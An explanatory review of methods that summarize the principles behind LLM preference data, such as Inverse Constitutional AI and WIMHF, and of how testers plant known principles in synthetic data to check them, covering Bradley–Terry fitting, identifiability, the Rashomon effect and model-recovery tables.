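# Testing methods that explain preference data on synthetic data with known principles

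## Preference data and the methods that explain it

Developers of language models collect hundreds of thousands of choices between pairs of responses and use them to train and rank models. Each choice records which response someone picked but not why. Since about 2024, researchers have been building methods that summarize, in plain English, the principles behind a set of choices, such as a liking for structured answers or a dislike of refusals. Nobody knows the true principles behind human choices, so these summaries can't be checked directly. Researchers instead test the methods on synthetic data, where they choose the principles themselves and see whether a method finds them.

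### Preference pairs and their uses

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the preferred response. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset. The user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologizes for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, which is longer, offers help, points out the two unfamiliar words and asks for more context. The label marks the longer response as preferred. HelpSteer2 also includes the annotator's written reasons, but most preference datasets don't.

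In current training, the labeler is often a model or a program rather than a person. *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centered open models, was trained on more than 200,000 preference pairs, with a frontier LLM (large language model) as the judge that supplied the preferred response. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the preference data for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, includes 125,000 pairs that came from a fixed heuristic and another 125,000 for which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser from responses by 23 open models.

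Developers commonly train on such pairs in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, a network that scores each response, so that preferred responses score above rejected ones. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the separate reward model with a score computed from the language model's probabilities relative to those of a fixed reference model. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) derives DPO from the RLHF objective.

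The best-known source of pairs for ranking models is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

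### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward models and the Arena ranking rest on the same piece of statistics, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeler preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

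In the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the scores means minimizing $-\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$ over the observed pairs, where $y_i^+$ is the preferred response and $y_i^-$ the rejected one. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect the fit, because the formula uses only the gaps. Arena uses the model with one score per language model instead of one per response. One reason for the choice, according to Arena's *FAQ*, is that the formula extends easily to other features, such as the style of an answer.

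Real labelers need not behave this way. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that in such cases the fitting procedure converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data, with closeness averaged over the comparisons that occur. They also show that someone making synthetic data, though not someone collecting votes, can guarantee a good fit by drawing the winning response to each prompt from a "good" generator and the losing one, independently, from a "bad" generator.

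Even a model that fits preference data perfectly gives each response a number without explaining it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. A human reader would guess that the student wants small classes and a liberal arts education. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to a general-purpose representation of the options treats all their differences as equally plausible causes, including the fact that Brown comes first alphabetically.

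### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a training technique, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, in which a model judges responses by a written list of principles, the constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, turn it around: start from the judgments and look for the constitution. Their method, ICAI, has a formal objective,

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n,$$

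where $p_o$ stands for the original labels, $c$ for a constitution of at most $n$ principles, and $p_M(c)$ for the labels that an LLM $M$ assigns when it has $c$ in its prompt. Agreement is the percentage of labels on which the two match. So the best constitution, by definition, is the short list that most helps an LLM reproduce the choices. The definition makes no mention of what the labelers had in mind.

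Nobody can search over all English sentences, so ICAI approximates the objective in five steps.

It first asks an LLM to read one pair with its label and propose candidate principles that would explain the choice, written as instructions such as "select the more polite output". By default it uses two different prompts and asks for several principles with each, to cover a wide range of possible rules. For the flurk pair, a natural candidate would be "select the more detailed response".

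The first step produces hundreds of near-duplicate principles, so the second step clusters them. An embedding model turns each principle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, groups the similar ones. The third step, subsampling, keeps one principle at random from each cluster.

An LLM then tests each remaining principle on every pair by voting that the principle favors the first response, favors the second, or is not relevant. Comparing these votes with the real labels gives the number of right and wrong votes for each principle.

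The last step drops principles that do not help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by right answers minus wrong ones, and keeps the top $n$. A principle that applies to many pairs can therefore rank above a more accurate one that applies to fewer. In a separate study of biases, Findeis and colleagues found that "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97% of their Chatbot Arena pairs and matched the label on 57% of those. A principle favoring numbered lists matched the label on 62% of the pairs it applied to, but it applied to only 46% of pairs. The first principle has about 14 more right answers than wrong ones per hundred pairs and the second has about 11 more, so the first ranks higher.

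When Findeis and colleagues removed testing and filtering from the procedure, performance fell on every dataset they tried, more than with any other change.

### What's In My Human Feedback

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, take another route with a method they call WIMHF. They start from how a preference dataset comes about. Somebody writes a prompt $p$, one or more models produce responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, and a labeler assigns the label $y$:

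$$\Pr(p)\cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p).$$

The middle factor determines the *measurable preferences*, the features on which the two responses differ. If both responses in every pair are secular, or both traditional, the dataset cannot measure a preference between secular and traditional values, whatever the labelers think. The last factor contains the *expressed preferences*, the features that predict the label.

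The preferences that can be measured from a dataset depend heavily on how its responses were generated. Annotators for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction, to hold conversations about values. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone, and whether the model engages with a sensitive subject. For Community Alignment, a single model was told to write four responses that reflect diverse values. Those responses differ in content, including whether they offer concrete suggestions or advice about mindset and whether they are optimistic or critical.

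WIMHF finds the measurable preferences first, without using the labels. An embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and subtracting one response's numbers from the other's gives a vector representing how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these difference vectors from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. Each feature value $z_j$ is positive if response A has more of the feature and negative if B does.

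At this stage a feature is only a direction in a vector space. An LLM puts it into words by reading five pairs on which the feature is strong and describing how the responses differ, for instance "uses emojis". A second LLM then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response in each better fits the description. The correlation between those marks and the feature's values is the description's *fidelity*. WIMHF discards any feature whose correlation is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of features tested.

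The labels come in at the end, in a logistic regression for each feature:

$$\Pr(y=1) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell_\Delta\big).$$

Here $y=1$ means that A won, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count. This is the Bradley–Terry curve with a named feature and length in place of the gap in scores. Length has its own term because labelers often favor longer answers, and the coefficient of any feature that tends to come with length would otherwise include that preference. With everything on a standard scale, a coefficient $\beta_j$ of 0.4 means that one standard deviation more of the feature raises the probability of winning from 50% to about 60%. To make the results easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues also report the average change in predicted win rate when a response has the feature, at equal length. On Arena data, Markdown-style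 formatting raises the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the user's request lowers it by 31.

ICAI can only find principles that an LLM proposes as possible reasons for a choice, while WIMHF can only find differences that show up in the embeddings. Factual correctness probably does not show up there, which is why Movva and colleagues remove prompts with objectively correct answers before they begin. In their comparison, WIMHF tends to find specific patterns and ICAI tends to find broad principles.

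Later work varies both designs. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applies the sparse autoencoder to AI judges' choices. Wojtowicz and his co-authors have an LLM write reasons for choosing either option and condense them into a few named dimensions. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), AI judges compare items and a statistical choice model aggregates their stated rationales.

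### Reconstruction accuracy

A constitution cannot predict anything until something applies it. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, call that something the executor. It may be an LLM with the constitution in its prompt, or a plain rule such as a majority vote among the principles. For an executor $E$ and $n$ pairs with labels $y_i$, reconstruction accuracy is the share of labels that the executor gets right:

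$$\mathrm{RA}(E) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{(E)} = y_i\big],$$

where $\hat{y}_i^{(E)}$ is its prediction for pair $i$. This is the agreement in ICAI's objective, and guessing scores 50%.

ICAI's accuracy on human data is modest. Clifford and colleagues ran it on three human datasets with six sets of models, and an LLM executor averaged 64.5% on pairs the method had not seen. A majority vote over the same principles reached 60.7%, and the two executors agreed on only 73% of pairs. Accuracy therefore depends on the executor as well as the constitution. An LLM executor can use its own background preferences to settle conflicts between principles and fill gaps, and when it does, part of the score comes from the LLM rather than the constitution.

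### Prediction, description and reasons

One might make three different claims about a set of reported principles: that they predict the labels, that preferred and rejected responses actually differ in the ways the principles name, or, most ambitiously, that they are the reasons the annotators had.

Features that predict preferences well can be hard to describe reliably. Wedgwood and colleagues compared several ways of extracting 32 features from pairs that AI judges had labeled. They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a fitted model ranks a random pair that response A won above a random pair that A lost, where guessing gives 0.5. Features extracted from a network trained on the judges' choices reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of the 32 had a description that held up on new pairs. WIMHF's kind of autoencoder gave 18 reliable descriptions, but its AUC was only 0.61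 to 0.66.

An explanation can correctly describe which responses annotators prefer and still be wrong about why. In the Community Alignment data, responses that emphasize environmental sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower. After Movva and colleagues read the examples, the likelier explanation was that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Indifference to the environment is a less likely reason, because three quarters of the annotators place themselves in the political center or on the left. In the flurk pair, the preferred response is more detailed, which is the obvious explanation for the choice, but the annotator's notes are about tone. The annotator wrote that the shorter response seemed "a little snarky" and that asking for English seemed dismissive.

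Neither team claims to have found the annotators' reasons. Findeis and colleagues write that they do not show causality and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and their software displays a warning about this with every constitution it generates. Movva and colleagues note that they cannot be sure their features causally affect anyone's choice. They add that a model can learn a feature that is not causal. This is a fair defense of aiming only to describe the data, since a model trained on the Community Alignment data may learn to avoid sustainability whatever the annotators meant. Still, the disclaimer is easy to forget. Findeis and colleagues themselves make a claim about reasons when they write that their constitutions suggest one group of PRISM annotators prefers a certain model *because* it is concise.

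Human data offers no good way to check such a statement. Predictions can be scored against held-out labels, and descriptions against the responses, but there is no record of the annotators' true reasons. Written explanations like the flurk annotator's come closest, but they are rare, and Movva and colleagues caution that they are often brief or noisy and that people struggle to describe their own reasoning. Testers therefore plant a principle by choosing a rule, labeling the data with it, and giving the labeled data to the method. Findeis and colleagues did this with three small datasets before they turned to human choices.

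## When the data can reveal a principle

A tester knows which principle was planted, but the labels may not contain enough information to identify it. Suppose the planted rule is "select the more detailed response", and in every pair the more detailed response is also the longer one. "Select the longer response" then produces the same labels. The labels give no basis for choosing between the two rules, so a method that reports the planted one has only guessed correctly. Partial overlap has occurred in practice. Timothy Kostolansky, in a 2024 thesis also titled *Inverse Constitutional AI*, relabeled real pairs with two principles that sometimes chose the same response.

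A principle is *identifiable* from a dataset if no other principle fits the data equally well, apart from rewordings such as "more polite" and "less rude". Identifiability depends on the data and the candidate principles, and a tester can check it before running any method. Without this check, the tester can't tell whether a wrong answer is due to the dataset or a right answer is due to luck.

Evidence for one candidate over another comes only from their *discriminating pairs*, the pairs on which they predict different preferences. On every other pair they make the same prediction, so both are right or both are wrong.

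### Two principles that mostly agree

Suppose detail and length choose the same response on 900 of 1,000 pairs. The labeler follows detail but makes random errors on 20% of pairs. Detail then has an expected accuracy of 80%. Length also matches 80% of the labels on the 900 shared pairs, but on the other 100 it is right only when the labeler errs:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

In general, if a fraction $d$ of pairs discriminates between two principles and the labeler errs at rate $\varepsilon$, the gap in accuracy is $d(1-2\varepsilon)$. Here the gap is only six percentage points, although on the discriminating pairs detail matches 80% of the labels and the other principle matches 20%.

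With 1,000 pairs, a six-point gap is more than enough to tell the two principles apart. Of the 100 discriminating pairs, about 80 favor detail and 20 favor length, a lead of 60. The standard deviation of the lead is $2\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 8$, so a tie would be 7.5 standard deviations below the expected result.

A test with 50 pairs is another matter, because it has only about five discriminating pairs. If it has exactly five, detail fails to lead whenever the labeler errs on three or more of them:

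$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{5-k} \approx 0.06.$$

Even that is optimistic, because the number of discriminating pairs varies from one random sample to the next, and an even number allows ties. Allowing for both, detail fails to lead in about 12% of 50-pair tests, and more than half of those failures are ties. In those tests, someone who knew both candidates and simply counted couldn't identify the planted principle. It would be unfair to expect more of a method that also has to generate the candidates.

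With five discriminating pairs, the chance of failure rises from 6% to about 24% if the label error rate is 35%, which is roughly the share of human labels that ICAI's constitutions predict incorrectly.

The remedy is to add pairs that discriminate between the principles. With a 20% error rate, 13 such pairs bring the chance of failure below 1%. A random sample would need about 130 pairs to include that many, but a tester could write 13 pairs in which the shorter response is the more detailed one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a similar fix for learning rewards from comparisons of short stretches of behavior. Comparisons between stretches of equal length can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step, so the researchers added 50 pairs with synthetic labels to each dataset.

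Successes need the same scrutiny, because an LLM that proposes detail when a dataset has no discriminating pairs is relying on its expectations about what people like. Even with all 1,000 pairs, ICAI might not choose between detail and length. Detail would have about 600 more right votes than wrong ones and length about 480 more, so both would rank high, and a constitution with room for several principles could easily include both.

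### The Rashomon effect

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to a common situation in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. As *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) describes it, the models have indistinguishable accuracy on held-out data but process the data in substantially different ways. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses the term *Rashomon set* for all the models that perform almost as well as the best one. For constitutions, with reconstruction accuracy as the measure and a small tolerance $\theta$, the set is

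$$\{c : \mathrm{RA}(c) \ge \max_{c'} \mathrm{RA}(c') - \theta\}.$$

The Rashomon effect is broader than a failure of identifiability because it includes rival explanations that more data would eventually rule out, such as length in a 50-pair test. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) points out that noise and small samples both increase the number of models that fit well. When several models fit the same data well, their explanations can conflict.

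In an example with real preferences, Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on PRISM twice, once with DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and once with GPT-4o-mini. The constitutions reached 65.7% and 66.0% on 400 held-out pairs, a difference of about one pair. The DeepSeek constitution includes principles about understanding the user's concern and the context of interpersonal relationships. The GPT-4o-mini constitution includes principles favoring responses that invite the user to elaborate and responses that give practical advice about cash flow.

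The example is weaker than it looks. Clifford and colleagues picked these two runs because their scores were so close, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. Also, an LLM applied each constitution, and some of the principles are very narrow ("provides more detailed cleaning steps"). Perhaps both runs scored about 66% mainly because the two LLMs have similar preferences.

Another of their comparisons avoids part of this problem by replacing the LLM executor with a majority vote. From the same candidate principles, they selected one constitution by individual scores and another by how well the principles worked together. The first approach tended to pick near-duplicates and the second gave a more varied list, but they averaged 62.7% and 61.5% accuracy on held-out pairs, a difference well within the margin of error.

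Findeis and colleagues warn that when several explanations fit a demographic group's choices, a malicious user could pick the one that supports a discriminatory claim.

### What comparisons reveal about a reward function

Some candidate principles fit the data equally well no matter how many labels are collected. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies which reward functions have this problem. It considers an agent that moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. A labeler compares two of these histories, called trajectories, and tends to prefer the one with the higher total reward, where later rewards may count for less.

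The argument treats a source of data as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into data. If the true reward function is $R^*$, the learner receives $f(R^*)$. Even a perfect learner with unlimited data can then only be sure of finding some $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R^*)$. More data from the same source cannot distinguish between reward functions that produce the same data.

The size of the group depends on what the labeler compares. If the labeler follows the Bradley–Terry model and compares every possible stretch of behavior, including single steps, the labels determine the reward for every step that can occur. Complete trajectories reveal less. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with the same number for every starting state, and add

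$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel, except for the term from the starting state. Every total shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes.

Labels with errors can reveal more than labels without them. Suppose a labeler gives detail a weight of 2 and politeness a weight of 1, and one response is more detailed while the other is more polite. An error-free labeler picks the detailed response, whether detail has a weight of 2 or 3. The two weightings give identical labels on every pair, so no method can tell from error-free labels which one a tester planted. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the detailed response wins 73% of these conflicts with the first weighting and 88% with the second, so a method could tell them apart given enough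 labels.

These theorems assume unlimited labels and a labeler who follows the model exactly, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge both as limitations. Neither assumption holds for human labelers. A synthetic test comes closer to meeting them because the tester programs the labeler and can generate as many labels as needed. The theorems also assume that the labeler compares everything, which is harder to achieve. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry and DPO identify differences in reward only for the kinds of comparison that the data cover.

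### Preferences and mistakes

Skalse and colleagues also assume that the learner knows how the labeler turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They start from the premise that behavior has two hidden sources: a reward function $R$, which represents what a person wants, and a "planner" $p$, which includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what the person does in each situation:

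$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann then assume the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, so more observation cannot help. Every reward function still fits, because for any $R$ there is a planner that ignores $R$ and produces $\pi$.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Any such pair determines $\pi$, so none can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself, but some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than $\pi$. One is that the person wants nothing and acts this way regardless. Another is that the person's only desire is to do exactly what they do.

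Simplicity can't distinguish a person's preferences from the opposite preferences. If $p$ and $R$ explain the behavior, so do $-p$ and $-R$, which describe a person who wants the opposite and always acts against what they want. Flipping the two signs adds almost nothing to the program's length. Similarly, a labeler who likes detail and errs on 20% of pairs produces the same labels, on average, as one who dislikes detail and errs on 80%.

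Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and that a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. Their result covers only languages in which operations such as flipping a sign are short. They also believe that any sensible account of human wants and biases is much more complex than the absurd ones. They support this only with qualitative arguments, such as how hard it is to specify a single bias precisely, and they call it a conjecture. The result about opposite preferences does not depend on this conjecture.

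A more practical objection is that people guess each other's preferences all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. Methods that explain preference data need such assumptions too. ICAI, for example, prompts an LLM for principles that would explain a choice, which assumes that labelers mostly choose what they like.

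This matters for claims about what the labeler values but not for descriptions of the data, since "detailed responses win 80% of the time" is true of both labelers above. A synthetic test can't help here, because the tester decides how the labeler's principle turns into labels, and nobody knows how that happens in people.

### The model-recovery table

Theorems like these cover idealized cases. Cognitive scientists use simulation to test more directly which explanations a particular dataset can distinguish. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends simulating data from each candidate model, fitting every candidate to each simulated dataset, and counting how often the model that generated the data scores best.

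Their example is a game in which a player makes 1,000 choices between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. They compare five models of the player:

- Model 1 presses buttons at random, perhaps favoring one side.
- Model 2 usually repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss.
- Model 3 learns the value of each machine from its payouts.
- Model 4 tends to repeat its own recent choices.
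- Model 5 combines models 3 and 4.

For each model, they drew parameters at random, simulated choices, and fitted all five models to them. The winner was the model with the lowest value of $-2\log\hat{L} + k\log T$, where $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the choices under the fitted model, $k$ is its number of parameters and $T$ is the number of choices. The second term penalizes complexity. They repeated this 100 times and made a table, called a confusion matrix, showing the percentage of datasets simulated from each model that each fitted model won.

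Model 1 won every time when it had generated the data, but model 5 won only 30% of the time on its own data. A win for model 5 is still more trustworthy than a win for model 1. If all five models are equally likely beforehand, there is a 97% chance that model 5 generated the data when it wins, but only a 54% chance for model 1. Those percentages imply that model 1 also won on about 85 of the 400 datasets that came from other models, and model 5 on only about one. Wilson and Collins therefore suggest reporting a table of these probabilities, called the inversion matrix, alongside the table of win rates.

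The results also depend heavily on noise. When Wilson and Collins made the simulated players more consistent, the models became much easier to tell apart, even though the game and the number of choices stayed the same.

The same exercise works for planted principles. For detail and length, with 50 pairs drawn from a large pool in which a tenth of pairs discriminate and with 20% labeling errors, the probabilities are:

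| Principle behind the labels | Detail fits better | Tie | Length fits better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Length | 5% | 7% | 88% |

With 1,000 pairs, the correct principle wins practically every time. A tester can make this table by counting and then run the method on the same simulated labels. If counting finds the planted principle and the method doesn't, the problem lies in the method. If counting fails too, the dataset is too small, too noisy or has too few pairs that distinguish between the principles.

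The table covers only the candidates that the tester thought of. Wilson and Collins raise this problem, and it is worse for preference data, where the candidates include any sentence an LLM might write. The best a tester can do is include rivals that agree with the planted principle on most pairs. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* uses a strict version of this test, with settings chosen so that the rival models' outputs had average correlations of 0.93 and 0.94 and any successful recovery would be convincing.

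The simulated noise should also be realistic. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* simulated 12 models with parameters estimated from its real participants and recovered nearly all of them. For preference data, that would mean matching the simulated error rate to that of human labels.

### A fair target

If two principles are equivalent on the data, the tester can either add pairs that distinguish them or accept both answers. Accepting both makes the target the whole class of principles that fit equally well, much as causal discovery often aims for a class of equivalent graphs. A method then gets full credit for reporting any member of the class, whether or not it is the one the tester planted.

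Whether the class is good enough depends on what the explanation is for. Skalse and colleagues put this as a condition. If $g(R)$ is whatever someone wants to compute from the reward function, the data are sufficient when

$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*),$$

so that all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result. For predicting labels on more responses of the same kind, detail and length are interchangeable if they never disagree on such responses. For predicting what a model will learn from the labels, they may not be. Training can lead a model to write responses unlike any in the dataset, such as long and padded ones, where the two principles disagree. A tester interested in training should therefore add pairs of that kind and require the method to find the right principle.

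Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this condition is hard to check and gives only a yes or a no, even when the candidates barely differ. They propose measuring the damage instead. For each possible answer $x$, find the candidate reward function $r$ under which $x$ would do worst, and choose the answer whose worst case is mildest:

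$$\min_{x}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \mathcal{L}(r, x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that fit the data and $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from using $x$ if $r$ is the truth.

Suppose detail and length explain the dataset equally well but disagree on 10% of new pairs. Reporting the wrong one would mean mispredicting 10% of an error-free labeler's choices. A tester might reasonably ignore the ambiguity if that figure were 1%, but insist on resolving it if it were 30%.

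The formula can go wrong, though, when it is used to choose an explanation. A rule that follows detail on half of the disputed pairs and length on the other half risks only 5%, so the formula selects it, although it is neither of the candidate principles. Lazzati and Metelli note that the best answer by this standard may not be one of the candidates. Such an answer is fine for prediction but makes little sense as an account of what the labeler was doing.

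An explanation can list all the candidate principles. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues for showing users the whole Rashomon set, meaning all the models that perform about equally well, and a preference-explanation method could do the same with its principles. If a 50-pair test ends in a tie between detail and length, the labels support only "detail or length", and a tester should count that answer as correct. With all 1,000 pairs, the tester can require "detail".

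## How a known principle is planted in feedback data

A tester can invent every part of a preference pair, or keep some parts from a real dataset and invent the rest. Inventing more makes the right answer more certain but makes the data less like human feedback. Existing tests use six main designs.

| Design | What is real | What the tester plants |
|---|---|---|
| Responses written to order | Nothing | Prompts, responses and labels |
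| One response rewritten | Prompts and one response per pair | The other response and the labels |
| Real pairs relabeled | Prompts and responses | All the labels |
| Real labels flipped | Prompts, responses and original labels | Only the reversal |
| Signal added to embeddings | The text | A change to the numbers that represent the text |
| Simulated population | At most the questions | The labelers and all their choices |

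### What each design can test

A tester can ask an LLM to write one response that follows the principle and one that doesn't. For the principle "prefer cats over dogs", Findeis and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write funny stories, some about people with cats and others about people with dogs. They gave each pair a prompt that asked only for a story about a pet, and labeled the cat story as preferred. This gives the tester full control over how many pairs there are and how often the principle applies. But it can't test whether a method would find the principle among the many small differences between real responses, because each synthetic pair has one glaring difference.

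Rewriting starts from a real response and keeps its subject matter. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* describes a test in which LLaMA-70B rewrote 500 responses from Chatbot Arena in thirteen tones, such as "friendly-and-personable". The researchers tried to rediscover the tone by comparing the rewritten responses with the originals. Henneking and Beger also used rewriting in a study of preference pairs. The weakness of this design is that an LLM that makes a response friendlier may also make it longer, and a method that reports length has then found a real difference that nobody meant to plant. Rewriting can't test whether a method separates a principle from changes that always come with it.

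Relabeling keeps both responses and changes only the label, as Kostolansky did in his MIT thesis. The responses keep their natural variety, but the tester can plant only principles on which they already differ. A person or model also has to judge which response follows the principle better, and any mistakes become errors in the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this second problem by using texts that people had already sorted by topic. The paper labels a Wikipedia article 1 if it belongs to one of a few chosen topics and 0 otherwise, so no LLM has to apply the rule.

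Flipping real labels takes even less work and needs no judge. But the tester controls only the direction of the preferences, so if nobody knows why people chose the original responses, the principles behind the reversed choices are also unknown. Flipping can test whether a method follows the data when an LLM would expect the opposite, but it can't test whether the method recovers a known principle.

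A tester can also leave the text unchanged and add a signal to its embeddings, as researchers have done with PRISM. This allows exact control over the strength of the signal, which is useful for methods such as WIMHF that search embeddings for features. But the tester can't check whether the method describes the feature correctly, because no response contains that feature.

In a simulated population, the tester invents the labelers as well, each with their own priorities and error rate. This is a natural way to test whether a method can distinguish groups of people who want different things, but it can't show that real people resemble the invented ones.

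### ICAI's synthetic datasets

Findeis and colleagues wrote three synthetic datasets, each with three principles and ten pairs per principle. They called the first "orthogonal" because they expected neither people nor LLMs to have a strong view on its principles: prefer cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The principles in the "aligned" dataset are to prefer truthful answers over false ones, helpful over useless, and polite over impolite. The "unaligned" dataset has the same pairs as the aligned one, with every label reversed.

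They ran ICAI six times on each dataset with GPT-3.5-Turbo, then measured how many of the labels the same LLM could reproduce with and without the constitution:

| Dataset | Without constitution | With constitution | Range with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 37.8% | 86.7% | 73.3–96.7% |
| Aligned | 100% | 92.2% | 83.3–100% |
| Unaligned | 0% | 84.4% | 73.3–100% |

The aligned scores are weak evidence about ICAI because the LLM already chose the right response every time. On the unaligned dataset, an LLM could score 100% without knowing any of the three planted principles, simply by choosing the response it would normally reject, so that result is less impressive than it looks. ICAI's median constitution for this dataset favors less empathy, less enthusiasm and more reluctance to help, but it omits the planted principle about false statements.

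The orthogonal dataset is the best test of the three, since a general sense of good and bad answers is little help in predicting preferences about ice cream. But it wasn't perfectly neutral, as the LLM matched only 38% of the labels without a constitution, while PairRM, an existing reward model, matched 73% without any training on them.

The constitutions for the orthogonal dataset mostly name the right things. The best one favors lemon ice cream, cats and the color blue, although the stated principle is "prefer green over blue". Most likely, the labels favor blue and the written description has the colors reversed. The best run matched 29 of the 30 labels, which would be very unlikely with a constitution that favored blue if the ten color labels favored green. The scripts that generated the data also list the preferred item first in the other two pairs, "cat" before "dog" and "lemon" before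 "raspberry", and they list "blue" before "green". ICAI probably found the right principle, but anyone scoring it against the description would have marked it wrong.

All ten pairs for a principle also came from essentially the same question. For truthfulness, GPT-3.5-Turbo either named the capital of the United States or made up a reason why it was Paris, so one of the unaligned constitutions includes a principle about "incorrect details about the US capital". This principle is much narrower than the planted one, but no pair in the dataset distinguishes the two.

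The biggest limitation is that ICAI was scored on the same 30 pairs it had used to write the constitution. After training on those pairs, PairRM scored 100% on all three datasets, which Findeis and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A constitution of five short sentences is harder to overfit than a neural network, but the US capital example shows that it can still fit the details of a small dataset. Findeis and colleagues also chose five principles after trying several lengths on the orthogonal data, where three worked less well. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, which seems right.

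### Flipped labels on AlpacaEval

Findeis and colleagues did use separate data for scoring in their next test. AlpacaEval contains 648 pairs, each with labels from four people. In each of six runs, they drew 65 pairs to write the constitution and another 65 to test it. They took the majority label for each pair and ran the experiment once with these labels and once with all of them flipped.

Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 73% of the original labels and 27% of the flipped ones. With a constitution, it matched 68% of the original labels and 66% of the flipped ones. So ICAI learned something from the flipped labels that carried over to new pairs. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for each purpose, GPT-4o matched 61% of the flipped labels with a constitution and 34% without one.

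The choice of executor made a big difference. When GPT-3.5-Turbo applied the constitutions that GPT-4o wrote, it matched only 39% of the flipped labels. A tester who used only GPT-3.5-Turbo to apply them might have concluded that the constitutions were useless.

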